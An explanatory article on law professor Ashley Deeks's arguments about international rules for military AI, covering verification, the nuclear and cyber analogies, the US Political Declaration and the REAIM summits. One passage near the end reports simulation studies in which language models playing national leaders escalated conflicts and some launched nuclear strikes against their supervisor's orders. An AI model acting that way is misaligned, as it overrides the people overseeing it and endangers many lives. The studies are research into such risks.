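# Ashley Deeks on international norms for military AI

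## Who Deeks is and why international rules matter to her argument

Ashley Deeks is an American professor of international and national security law at the University of Virginia. She argues that states are unlikely to agree on a binding global treaty on military artificial intelligence (AI) unless a major crisis pushes them to. Until then, she expects rules to come from promises without legal force, arrangements among small groups of allies, statements by individual governments, and domestic law.

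Deeks came to the subject as a government lawyer. She spent ten years in the State Department's legal office, including a posting to the US embassy in Baghdad during Iraq's constitutional negotiations, according to the Miller Center's *The Double Black Box*. There she worked on conventional weapons and the law of armed conflict (the existing rules on how war may be fought), according to the student who introduced her at a UVA Law webinar. She joined the Virginia faculty in 2012 and took leave in 2021–22 to serve as deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and military policy for the president. Oxford University Press published her book *The Double Black Box* in 2025. Most of it is about oversight inside the United States, but its sixth chapter, on the obstacles to international regulation, grew out of her March 2023 paper, *National Security AI and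 the Hurdles to International Regulation*.

### National security AI

Deeks uses "national security AI" to mean AI used by military, intelligence and other security agencies, including in weapons. Public debate has concentrated on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. She considers that debate important but too narrow. In *The Double Black Box*, a podcast episode about the book (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), she described high-risk tools as mainly those that can kill people or lead to their detention. She then added cyber tools, which may do neither at first.

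Deeks worries that a US cyber system and a foreign one could trade attacks faster than people can follow, and that the exchange could grow into an armed conflict no official chose to start, as she also warned in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*. She made this the book's case study because she thought truly autonomous tools would appear first in cyber operations, and because these operations show how quickly Congress could lose its constitutional role in decisions to use force.

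Much other military AI is used for analysis. The Defense Department already uses computer vision to search thousands of hours of drone footage for threatening activity and possible targets. In the webinar, Deeks listed other questions that armies and intelligence agencies might use algorithms to answer, such as who is most dangerous, who is connected to whom, and where a patrol should go. These tools don't fire weapons, but an officer may detain or strike someone based on their predictions. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would therefore cover only part of what concerns her, even if it were strict and every state obeyed it.

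The book assumes that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any mental task about as well as a person, is not imminent. In the webinar, given while she was still writing the book, Deeks said that all bets would be off if it arrived. By 2025 she was less ready to set the possibility aside. When law professor Alan Rozenshtein, interviewing her, put the odds of its arrival within a few years at about even, she replied that it would magnify the problem and that many of her remedies would still apply.

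### The double black box

The book's title describes one closed system inside another. The outer box is official secrecy. Governments classify information to keep it from adversaries, which also keeps it from their own citizens and many of their officials. For example, a Justice Department lawyer with clearance for a case about nuclear secrets learns nothing about a counter-terrorism operation overseas.

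The inner box is the AI system. In the webinar, Deeks gave the example of programmers who show an algorithm 1,000 lung X-rays, half of them showing cancer, and tell it which are which. They then test it on 200 new images. She said such systems now do better than doctors, though people do not always know how the algorithm reaches its answer. If an agency uses a system like that in a classified programme, the few people with permission to examine a decision may be unable to reconstruct how it was made.

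Rozenshtein objected that people are opaque too, and often give false reasons for what they did without knowing it. Deeks accepted the point but answered that Congress can summon the secretary of the treasury, ask questions, and keep asking if the replies seem unreasonable. This is harder to do with a machine, whose explanation may sound sensible but have nothing to do with how it reached its result.

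She judges secret government action by four standards, which she calls public law values: legality, competence, accountability and the giving of reasons. An excerpt from the book, the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, has an example of the trouble AI causes for each:

- **Legality.** A government lawyer may be unable to find out what data a contractor used to train a system, or what factors the system weighs.
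- **Competence.** Staff of a national commission on AI interviewed numerous officials who freely admitted that they did not understand basic AI concepts.
- **Accountability.** After a drone strike kills civilians, outsiders already struggle to learn whether the Pentagon or the CIA carried it out. An algorithmic error adds developers and contractors to the list of those who might be at fault.
- **Giving reasons.** It is harder to make officials justify a choice when the system behind it does not reveal how it got there.

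These standards concern how a government acts and leave open what it may do. Deeks chose them because, in a polarised country, she expects more agreement on procedure than on questions such as whether the United States should use AI to interfere in foreign elections.

### From international agreements back to domestic law

An international ban would work differently, because it would settle in advance what governments may not do. If states agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons, and kept their word, nobody in Congress would have to ask whether an AI command system was lawful or reliable, because none would exist. This is why Deeks takes up international rules in a book about American oversight. She told Rozenshtein and colleagues that taking some uses "off the table" beforehand would make the domestic box smaller.

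The benefit depends on states keeping the agreement, and the secrecy it was meant to reduce could also hide a violation. Deeks lectured at Carnegie Mellon University in spring 2026, and Handrinos (2026), in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*, traced her scepticism about such agreements to the practical difficulty of enforcing limits. In the podcast, Deeks put more weight on mistrust among the states that have these tools or want them. She draws her comparison from attempts to regulate hostile cyber operations (states' harmful operations against other states' computer systems), which have had modest success, and rejects the more hopeful comparison with nuclear arms control.

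So she turns to domestic law. Her main proposal is a statute, modelled on the one that governs covert action, that would require the president to personally approve very high-risk uses of national security AI and to notify Congress. She also looks to allies, because a NATO partner in a joint operation can often see American tools that the American public cannot, and can withhold cooperation if it dislikes them.

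These remedies also have problems. Faiza Patel, a national security specialist at the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, reviewed the book for the website Lawfare. In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (2025), she points out that the covert-action model depends on separate, identifiable actions that an agency can report, whereas an AI system that supports battlefield command may run continuously. Somebody would have to decide which of its outputs count as reportable actions.

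Deeks accepts that rivalry with China, which helps make a treaty unlikely, may also keep Congress from acting. At Carnegie Mellon she predicted that Congress would keep taking small steps unless a major crisis forced larger ones, which is close to her forecast for treaties. She argues for domestic law because she expects more from it than from international agreement, though she does not expect a great deal from either.

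### Four forms a rule can take

Deeks is pessimistic specifically about new binding global rules. States have other ways to set limits, and the differences are easiest to see with one example, a ban on machines choosing human targets.

| Form | How the ban might read | What it would oblige a state to do | If the state broke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding treaty | "No party shall use a weapon that selects a person as a target without a human decision." | Obey, if it has joined. A state that stays out owes nothing under the treaty. | It would violate international law. Other parties could demand that it stop and make amends. |
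| Non-binding norm, or soft law | "States should not use a weapon that selects a person as a target without a human decision." | Nothing in law. A state that endorses the text makes a political promise. | It would face criticism and lose trust, but no state would have a legal claim. |
| Unilateral statement | "Our forces will not use a weapon that selects a person as a target without a human decision." | Normally nothing towards other states. Its own forces must follow the policy while it stands. | Officials might face discipline at home. The government could also rewrite the policy without asking anyone. |
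| Existing law of armed conflict | "No commander may use such a weapon where it cannot tell fighters from civilians." | Obey, whether or not it has signed anything new. | It would violate international law, and courts could try individuals for serious violations as war crimes. |

A binding treaty creates a legal duty for each state that joins it, and gives the other parties a legal claim if a state fails in that duty. The duty may still go unenforced, because there is no world police force and international courts can generally hear a case against a state only if that state has accepted their authority.

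A non-binding text can also lead to a binding one, though slowly. Patel's example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The UN General Assembly took another 18 years to approve a treaty on civil and political rights, and ten more passed before enough states had joined for it to take effect.

One existing unilateral statement is a 2023 Defense Department directive that requires commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Patel notes that it gives no guidance on what "appropriate" means or who decides. If Congress wrote a similar but clearer rule into a statute, the executive could no longer change it alone, which is why domestic law appeals to Deeks.

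The last row of the table differs from the others because existing law contains only general principles, not an express ban on machines choosing human targets. Distinction requires an attacker to tell fighters and military objects from civilians, proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive for the military gain, and precautions require the attacker to take feasible steps to spare civilians. These principles bar a machine from choosing human targets only if it cannot comply with them. The US government has argued that this is enough and that no new treaty is needed, since machines do not get tired or seek revenge and might in time spare more civilians than soldiers do.

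Deeks calls that argument reasonable, but she doubts that anyone could soon be confident that an autonomous system complied with the law. She cites an experiment by Lisa Shay and colleagues, who asked 52 programmers to turn a speed limit into code and apply it to real driving data. One group was to follow the letter of the law, another its intent, and another a detailed specification. The groups issued very different numbers of tickets to the same drivers, partly because programmers had to decide questions like whether three seconds of speeding counted the same as three minutes. Proportionality is much vaguer than a speed limit, which is about as definite as law gets. Deeks acknowledges, though, that confining a weapon to an area without civilians would make compliance easier.

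The choice of form would have mattered in cases that have already happened. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes a swarm of ten autonomous drones that hit a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years earlier and killed at least two combatants. If Ukraine had joined the treaty in the table, the attack would have broken international law. If it had only endorsed the norm, other states could have accused it of breaking its word. If it had announced its own policy, the matter would have been mostly between the government and its forces. Existing law permits attacks on enemy soldiers, so the main question under that law would be whether the operators had taken enough care to establish that no civilians were in the area. Castellanos-Jankiewicz concludes that law written for human decisions no longer fits such weapons and that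 states need new rules.

Small-group cooperation, meaning rule-making among a few like-minded states, can take any of these forms. The states might be NATO members or the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Deeks expects such groups to settle many of the details in private, including how to test a system and which senior officials must approve its use.

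Two wider forums are central to the attempt to make rules for everyone. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a UN treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus and discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of international summits, first held in The Hague in February 2023. Its norms are non-binding, as are those in the US-led Political Declaration of the same year. The CCW's parties can make binding rules by adding protocols to the treaty, but in 2025 Deeks described the CCW as the place where states had been working on vague, non-binding norms for AI.

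## Why Deeks compares military AI with cyber operations and not nuclear weapons

People who want a treaty on military AI often point to the Cold War. Despite decades of preparing to destroy each other, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict missile defences, eliminate a whole class of missiles and cap their long-range arsenals. Treaty supporters reason that if those two could limit nuclear weapons, today's rivals can limit AI. Denise Garcia, who supports a ban on autonomous weapons, also draws encouragement from agreements on chemical weapons, the oceans and outer space, according to Global Policy's *Book Review* of her *The AI Military Race*. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) chose the nuclear comparison in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* partly because no other field has so long a record of hostile superpowers building agreements that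 each side could verify.

In her 2023 paper, Deeks called approaches based on comparing military AI with nuclear weapons "deeply flawed", and she has given two sets of reasons. The earlier set is in *The Hurdles to International Regulation of AI Tools*, her January 2023 essay for the Lieber Institute. She wrote that the threat from AI seemed less tangible than the nuclear threat and, "for now, less existential". She added that the leading AI states guard their AI work closely and, unlike the two superpowers, see their positions as different from one another's.

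In her July 2025 interview with Rozenshtein and colleagues, Deeks put more emphasis on the technology. She said that nuclear weapons are hard to make, that governments build them, that they have little civilian use, and that they are "things you can count". She described AI as more or less the opposite. Fundamentally, she said, the main powers do not trust each other to comply.

These reasons are not equally strong. The one about counting matters most, because several of the others depend on it.

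### Counting warheads and checking software

New START, the last treaty that capped US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, but its inspections show what "countable" means. The two governments exchanged lists of how many warheads sat on each missile. Inspectors could pick a missile at short notice and count its warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them. The treaty's *New START Annex Inspections* also gave inspectors the right to read each missile's unique identifier.

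Suppose Russia lists missile 212 as carrying four warheads. American inspectors ask to see that missile, check its identifier and count the covered shapes on it. If they count five, the list is false. They learn almost nothing beyond the count, so even a suspicious host can accept the inspection.

Now suppose the same inspectors have to enforce a rule that no drone may attack a person until a human has approved the target. They can count the drones, but a drone that waits for approval may look exactly like one that doesn't. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, makes this point about "smart" and "dumb" weapons generally, since inspectors may be able to see a weapon's sensors but not its algorithm. If the inspectors ask to see the software, the host has good reason to refuse, because the code might show an enemy how to defeat the weapon. Even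 if the host agrees and the inspectors find the human approval requirement switched on, the host can switch it off after they leave and update its whole fleet much faster than it could build a missile.

A rule that the software must tell fighters from civilians would be even harder to verify. Reading the code would not show whether the software complies, because a neural network's behaviour depends on huge quantities of numbers it learned in training. Fujimoto and Benz concede that the methods for interpreting these networks do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

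Nuclear inspection was sometimes difficult, but inspectors had physical differences to measure. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Inspectors at a nuclear plant can likewise test how far its uranium has been enriched, whereas inspectors at an AI data centre would find no physical trace separating permitted computations from forbidden ones, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out.

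Negotiators could get around this by regulating something visible. CNAS suggests that states worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they run. Cold War treaties took the same approach when they banned whole classes of missile and not just the nuclear-armed ones. But small armed drones have become so useful in Ukraine that few armies would give up all of them to get rid of the autonomous ones.

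Better technology may also help. A computer can produce a mathematical proof that a declared AI model generated a given answer, without revealing the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites a 2024 result in which one such proof took 803 seconds for a single output of a mid-sized language model. That is too slow for a drone in flight but might be fast enough for a later audit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that inspections of military production sites could be ready in two to four years, and describes political will and privacy as the larger barriers.

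Deeks slightly overstates the problem when she says AI cannot be counted, because inspectors can count drones, chips and data centres. However, they cannot yet confirm what the software on a weapon does, or that its behaviour will stay the same.

Her point that AI is dual-use, with both civilian and military uses, supports a narrower conclusion than she draws. CNAS compares a ban on all military AI to a nineteenth-century promise to fight without industrial technology, which nobody could have kept. But states did ban particular products of industrial chemistry, such as exploding bullets and poison gas, while their civilian chemical industries continued. A ban on one use of AI could work the same way if states could define that use clearly.

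A more serious obstacle is that military AI is easier to make than nuclear weapons. A bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and a small group of suppliers can restrict both. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) finds no equivalent for AI. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of them into China despite American controls. A treaty among governments also would not bind groups like the Houthis in Yemen, who have already used large drones against Saudi Arabia. In the UVA Law webinar, Deeks worried about such groups getting small, precise autonomous drones.

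### Secrecy, rank and mistrust

As Deeks states it, secrecy is the weakest of her reasons, because states also hid their nuclear programmes. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in secret in 1949. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recounts that the United States found out when British and American weather aircraft fitted with paper filters picked up radioactive samples. Rivals can detect a bomb test from a distance in this way, but they can't collect samples of an algorithm, so the contrast depends on verification rather than on secrecy itself.

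The claim that states see themselves as differently placed has better support. A government that thinks it is ahead in AI has little wish to halt the competition, and one that thinks it is behind does not want to be held there. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that Moscow rejected the plan because it looked like a way to preserve American dominance. In their account, the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower had become vulnerable to the other.

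This history supports Deeks's argument for now but does not suggest that the obstacle is permanent. The two superpowers were not equals in 1946 either. If the leading AI states came to believe that none of them could win, they might bargain as the superpowers eventually did.

Mistrust alone cannot explain why there is no treaty, because the United States and the Soviet Union mistrusted each other and still signed several. Irma Arguello, an arms control specialist, argued in June 2026 that nuclear cooperation often rested less on trust than on converging security interests. The two sides could also check on each other, which made mistrust much less of an obstacle. The first agreements to limit strategic arms, in the 1970s, relied on means such as satellite photographs for verification, so neither side had to take the other's word.

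Mistrust is also a bigger obstacle when more states are involved. The most elaborate nuclear treaties needed only two signatures, but Deeks named eight states whose mistrust hinders agreement on military AI: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Israel, Iran and North Korea.

### Chemical weapons, landmines and aviation

Military AI may differ from nuclear weapons without closely resembling cyber operations. Chemical weapons may be a closer match because, like AI, they come from an industry with enormous civilian uses, and a binding treaty bans them almost everywhere. States have declared 97 production facilities under that treaty, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The treaty also lets a state demand a surprise inspection of another,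 though none has done so. The convention on biological weapons has no formal verification system, and states have notoriously violated it.

The ban on chemical weapons shows that states can agree to prohibit one military use of a dual-use technology, but armies could give up gas without losing much. CNAS finds that most successful bans cover weapons that are not especially effective, and that states keep weapons they consider decisive, however horrible. States have kept nuclear weapons for this reason. Many governments expect AI to be decisive, which seems a stronger reason for pessimism than some of those Deeks gives.

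Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons may prefer the example of landmines. The 1997 ban has no inspectors and relies on states to report the destruction of their own stocks, so its drafters did not have to solve verification first. It also helped lead to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China have never joined either treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons among willing states would show that binding rules are possible on a smaller scale, but it would not contradict Deeks's forecast, which is about a binding global agreement.

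AI Frontiers shares Deeks's objection to the nuclear model, but its alternative is bodies like those that set international standards for aviation and telecommunications. This makes sense for civilian AI, because airlines everywhere gain when aircraft follow the same rules, and telephone companies gain when their networks connect. Armies gain much less from sharing standards for targeting software with an enemy, so the proposal does not help much with the tools that concern Deeks.

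### If the threat becomes existential

When Deeks wrote that AI seemed "for now, less existential" than nuclear weapons, she was assuming that AI would stay fairly narrow. In the undated webinar, apparently from late 2022, she assumed that artificial general intelligence would not arrive in the next decade, "if ever". She later told Rozenshtein that she thought the pressures on the United States to act lawfully and to keep up with rivals were roughly in balance, and that an adversary with general AI would upset that balance. In 2025 she thought that general AI would magnify the problem, but that it might also change her analysis in ways she had not worked out.

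AI has advanced quickly since Deeks wrote her essay, and Fujimoto and Benz now describe the risks of military AI as comparable to nuclear ones. Their evidence includes experiments in which researchers asked language models to play national leaders. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that all five models they tested tended to escalate conflicts, sometimes suddenly. Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 newer models and reported that some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. These simulations show what might happen if a government gave such a model real authority, which governments can still choose not to do.

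Official warnings about advanced AI also became more urgent in 2026. They bear on Deeks's premise, which is about how dangerous the technology *seems* to the states that would have to limit it. But a government that thinks advanced AI could threaten its survival has a reason to seek limits and also a reason to develop it before other states do.

The warnings mostly concern the most powerful general systems, not drones that can pick out a tank. This difference matters for verification because developers train the most powerful systems in very large data centres, while targeting software can be copied onto a small chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that intelligence agencies probably already know where these data centres are. Inspectors could find them, though they might struggle to tell what a data centre is computing.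 Progress since 2023 has therefore weakened Deeks's premise a good deal for the most advanced AI and much less for autonomous weapons. Her 2025 reasons for rejecting the nuclear comparison did not depend on that premise, and she did not say that AI was the smaller danger.

### The cyber model

Deeks compares military AI with hostile cyber operations because both depend on software that governments keep secret, that has civilian counterparts and that many actors can produce. She expects the two fields to overlap more as AI takes over parts of cyber operations.

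Most states accept that existing international law applies to cyber operations, including the law of armed conflict, human rights law and the rules on when a state may use force, but they disagree about what it requires. For example, they have not settled whether an operation that disables a hospital's computers without physically damaging anything counts as an attack. Groups of government experts at the UN have added some non-binding norms, which Deeks calls "pretty vague". Close allies work out more detailed rules in private, and individual governments publish their own positions.

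Governments also act against states they accuse of misconduct. The United States has imposed sanctions, and its prosecutors have charged Chinese, Russian and Iranian officials over cyber attacks on targets such as dams and elections. Deeks acknowledged in the webinar that few of the accused are likely to stand trial, but she values indictments as a signal of what the United States, and often its allies, consider unacceptable. Her 2023 paper adds espionage and covert action as ways to slow an adversary down.

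Some of these methods would carry over to military AI more easily than others. A government could freeze the assets of a company that sold targeting software to an abusive regime, much as it freezes those of a hacking group. Indictments would be harder. Breaking into a dam's computers is a crime under American law, but a foreign soldier who launches an autonomous drone at enemy troops may have committed no crime, because the law of armed conflict allows soldiers to attack each other. Prosecutors would need evidence of something more, such as an unlawful attack on civilians. Deeks was tentative about prosecutions, telling Rozenshtein that governments had used criminal law "on the margins" in cyber and that "maybe" they would do the same for misuses of AI.

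One could also object that the cyber record is discouraging. *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, from the London defence institute RUSI, describes how Western governments have built up their use of sanctions and public accusations. Over the same period, the scale of attacks and the habit of planting access in foreign networks for later use have pushed cyber threats to the top of national security agendas. This does not prove sanctions useless, since nobody can count the attacks they prevented, but it is hard to call the result a success.

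Deeks described progress on cyber norms as "pretty modest and pretty non-linear". She compares military AI with cyber operations to forecast what states will do, and weak results in cyber do not make that forecast wrong. They do suggest that if she is right, the rules for military AI will restrain states only a little. Patel thinks her scepticism is probably justified but points out that international norms often take decades to form, so slow progress in cyber may be an early stage.

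### The five predictions of January 2023

The Lieber Institute essay turns the cyber comparison into five predictions about autonomous weapons:

1. States will not reach a binding global agreement with new rules "unless and until there is a major crisis".
2. They may manage "basic agreement" on how current international law covers these weapons, although some will contest it.
3. Close allies can usefully "set guardrails" for some uses, if only within their own circle.
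4. The United States, Russia and China may agree to keep autonomous tools out of a few "very narrow areas", of which nuclear command and control is one example.
5. Individual governments, acting unilaterally, will do most of the work to "sketch out expectations" for state conduct, through their own statements and indictments.

Two months later, her longer paper applied the same reasoning to national security AI as a whole. Three years of progress in AI did not change her basic view. In the Carnegie Mellon lecture that Handrinos reported in March 2026, she drew again on the history of cyber operations and said that the UN Charter and the law of armed conflict would continue to play a role, which fits her second prediction.

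Some of the predictions are harder to test than others. Deeks set no dates and did not define a major crisis. The first prediction allows for a treaty after such a crisis, so only a global treaty agreed in fairly calm conditions would clearly refute it. The second and fourth are about what "may" happen, so a failure to agree would not contradict them. Deeks also expects much of the work among allies to be private, so useful work could be going on without outsiders knowing. The fifth is easier to check because governments publish their statements and indictments, which anyone can compare with the norms that states have jointly endorsed.

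## The US Political Declaration and the REAIM summits as non-binding norms

In February 2023, a month after Deeks published her five predictions, the United States introduced the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* at the first REAIM summit in The Hague. The declaration took its present form that November. It creates no legal duties, but governments that endorse it make a political promise to follow ten measures, publicly announce their endorsement, and release "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures.

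### What the endorsing states promise

The Declaration covers much more than weapons. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser who helped develop it, and Chris Jenks, a legal adviser to the US Army, explained its terms in a commentary. Steene and Jenks (2023) take "military AI capabilities" to include intelligence analysis, tools that advise commanders, and even payroll and recruitment software. This scope is closer to Deeks's idea of national security AI than the scope of a treaty on autonomous weapons would be.

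Suppose an army buys a system that searches drone footage and recommends targets. Under the Declaration, it should take steps, such as a legal review, to ensure it uses the system lawfully. Senior officials should oversee the system's development and deployment, since mistakes could kill people. Engineers should define exactly what the system is for and keep testing it for that purpose throughout its life. Operators should have enough training to know its limits and resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. The army should be able to switch the system off if it behaves in unintended ways.

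The army would still make most of the important decisions. The Declaration sets no maximum error rate and does not require a person to approve each strike. Steene and Jenks want stricter testing where a failure would do more harm, but each government judges the harm for itself. They also point out that the measure on senior oversight covers development and deployment, but not use. A senior official might therefore review the targeting system before the army fields it and never look at the strikes it recommends.

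Under another measure, a state's own "relevant defense personnel" should be able to audit a system's data and design. Steene and Jenks stress that this transparency does not extend to outsiders. In Deeks's double black box, the measure would open the inner box to some people already inside the outer one. That could help a government lawyer who needs to know what data a contractor used, but not the public.

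Another gap is that the endorsing states promise only that their "military organizations" will adopt the principles. Brianna Rosen, a national security specialist at the University of Oxford and the website Just Security, concludes in *How to Make Military AI Governance More Robust* (2024) that the CIA has no obligation to follow them, even when it uses AI to find targets for military action. Deeks is as concerned about intelligence agencies as about armies, so this is a large omission by her standards.

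### From February to November 2023

The first version of the US Political Declaration was in effect a unilateral statement. Its 12 principles mostly restated American policy, and no other government publicly signed it, according to CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024).

The Declaration's sentence on bias developed from American policy. In 2020 the Defense Department promised to take "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias" in its own AI. NATO adopted a similar principle the next year but wrote "proactive steps", and the Declaration uses NATO's phrase. Steene and Jenks explain that "unintended" is there because an army may want some biases, for example in a promotion system that favours soldiers with language skills.

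In November the United States issued a revised version with ten measures. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, compared it with the earlier version in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use of AI* (2024). She found that the drafters had added material on automation bias and on using AI to protect civilians. They had also removed the provision on nuclear weapons decisions, and the November text does not mention nuclear weapons. Kahn thought a separate pledge among nuclear powers could be an "easy win", since the United States, Britain and France already kept humans in control of such decisions. Deeks instead proposes a domestic statute that, according to Patel, would prohibit AI in nuclear command and control.

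The revised text attracted far more support. By 1 November 2023, 32 states had endorsed it. Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, reported for the Defense Department that the number had reached 47 later that month. It rose to 49 by January 2024. Growth then slowed, and Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"?*, give a total of 51. Dropping the nuclear passage may have made the text easier to sign, but the United States was also seeking endorsements at the time, so it is impossible to tell from the numbers which mattered more.

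The endorsers include Britain, Japan and Singapore, but also Libya and Malawi, so the group is wider than America's usual allies. China, Russia and Israel had still not endorsed the declaration in August 2024. Rosen considered their absence a serious problem because Ukraine and Gaza were where armies were trying out military AI.

### The three REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits, which bring together companies, academics and campaigners as well as governments. Each summit has produced its own document, so China could endorse the first one without also endorsing the US Declaration.

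| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 57 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit, 45 by July 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

In the Hague document, governments did little more than agree to keep talking and invite each other to write national strategies. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law, lists Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa among the notable absentees. Every permanent member of the UN Security Council endorsed the document except Russia, which the organisers had not invited.

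The Seoul document was broader, covering AI in intelligence, command and cyber operations. The risks it listed included arms races, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict. It also contained a principle on keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, months after the Declaration's drafters had taken theirs out. Rosen recounted in Just Security's *Strategic Risks of AI and Recapping the 2024 REAIM Summit* (2024) that about 30 of the governments present did not endorse the document. This disappointed her because she thought its principles were "quite banal". China was one of those governments, but she said its representatives had privately told participants they were worried about Israel's use of AI in Gaza, so its refusal did not mean that its officials were indifferent.

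REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026), the A Coruña document, has the most practical detail. It invites governments to keep audit trails, set up incident reporting, and name an official to coordinate responsible use of military AI. It also suggests that they compare their methods of legal review, visit each other's facilities and arrange ways to communicate in a crisis. Much of this is optional even for a non-binding text. States should "consider" risk assessments, for example, and share information "where consistent with national security". The document also warns that AI, including artificial general intelligence, may advance faster than the methods for checking it.

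The document again omits the nuclear principle. A commission of experts linked to REAIM had recommended a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts. None of these is in the document, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), an analysis from RSIS, a Singapore research institute. RSIS attributes the nuclear omission to nuclear-armed states not wanting conditions on how they use their arsenals. That is a good reason for them to reject a binding agreement, but it explains less well why the document omits a non-binding principle, which the United States and Britain had accepted in Seoul.

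Only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña signed the declaration on the day, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Others joined later, and Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists 45 in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), still well below the total for Seoul. RSIS attributes the fall partly to the summit's postponement from 2025, which lost it momentum, and partly to worsening relations between the United States and both China and Europe. The summit closed with no indication of whether there would be a fourth.

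### Whether vague promises are useful

Kahn defends the Declaration as a confidence-building measure, an arrangement that helps states avoid misreading each other. Her Cold War examples include the hotline between Washington and Moscow, a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, and a 1975 requirement to give notice of major troop movements. Each dealt with one way a misunderstanding might escalate. She expects the Declaration to work in the same gradual way, alongside later agreements on more specific problems.

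Unlike the Declaration, the hotline connected the two main rivals, which weakens the comparison. The Declaration can do little to clarify intentions between the United States and China if China has not joined. It might still achieve Kahn's other aim of making each army's systems less likely to malfunction. Better testing in the United States would help even if China had not signed anything, because a faulty American system could start a crisis between them.

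Campaigners for a treaty have been much harsher. An official of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons, called the February version "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and accused Washington of trying to undermine a treaty. The November text does commit endorsers to promoting the measures "without prejudice to ongoing discussions" elsewhere. Austria, Chile and Pakistan have each proposed binding rules on autonomous weapons and also endorsed the non-binding A Coruña document, so for these governments, at least, it has not replaced the demand for a treaty.

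Rosen called the Seoul principles the "lowest common denominator". CNAS (2023) had already answered a similar complaint about the Declaration, arguing that its broad wording was a strength because many countries could easily agree to it. The Declaration's 50 or so endorsements support that argument. The summits support it less well, since about a third of the governments in Seoul did not endorse even principles that Rosen thought banal.

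Lack of enforcement is a more serious problem. Rosen doubts that outsiders could tell when a government had broken its commitments, because they cannot see a weapon's software. The Declaration also provides no penalty for doing so.

Governments can, however, turn the principles into binding orders for their own forces. The Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, which Steene and Jenks cite as an example of senior oversight, requires high-level reviews before formal development and again before fielding, with some exceptions. An American officer who ignored the directive would be breaking a department rule, not just a diplomatic promise, although the department can rewrite that rule.

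### How the texts fit Deeks's forecast

Deeks discussed the regulation of military AI in June 2024 with Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2024), in *Ashley Deeks and Mark Klamberg on AI and National Security*. She gave a fuller account of non-binding norms in the July 2025 interview with Rozenshtein and colleagues, but did not mention the Declaration or REAIM there. Applying her cyber model to them is therefore an inference.

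The Declaration and the REAIM summits fit Deeks's model fairly well. In cyber, a wide group of states endorsed vague norms and left the details to governments and close allies, and the same has happened with military AI. The February version of the Declaration also matches her prediction that individual governments would do most of the work of setting expectations. REAIM's record has been as uneven as progress on cyber norms.

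The Declaration's wide membership is a partial exception. In her January 2023 essay for the Lieber Institute, Deeks expected close allies to set guardrails "at least among themselves", and ten months later a group that included Libya had endorsed common principles. But those principles were general, and Deeks never ruled out wider agreement at that level.

In a 2024 article, *Delegating War Initiation to Machines*, Deeks also considers whether a leader may lawfully let a machine decide to use force, a subject the Declaration barely touches. In UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*, she gave the example of a cyber system that answers an attack by triggering implants already hidden in the attacker's networks, causing physical damage. She compares such arrangements to President Eisenhower's decision to authorize seven military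 officials to launch nuclear weapons. She treats this mainly as a problem for domestic law and urges Congress to require strong oversight.

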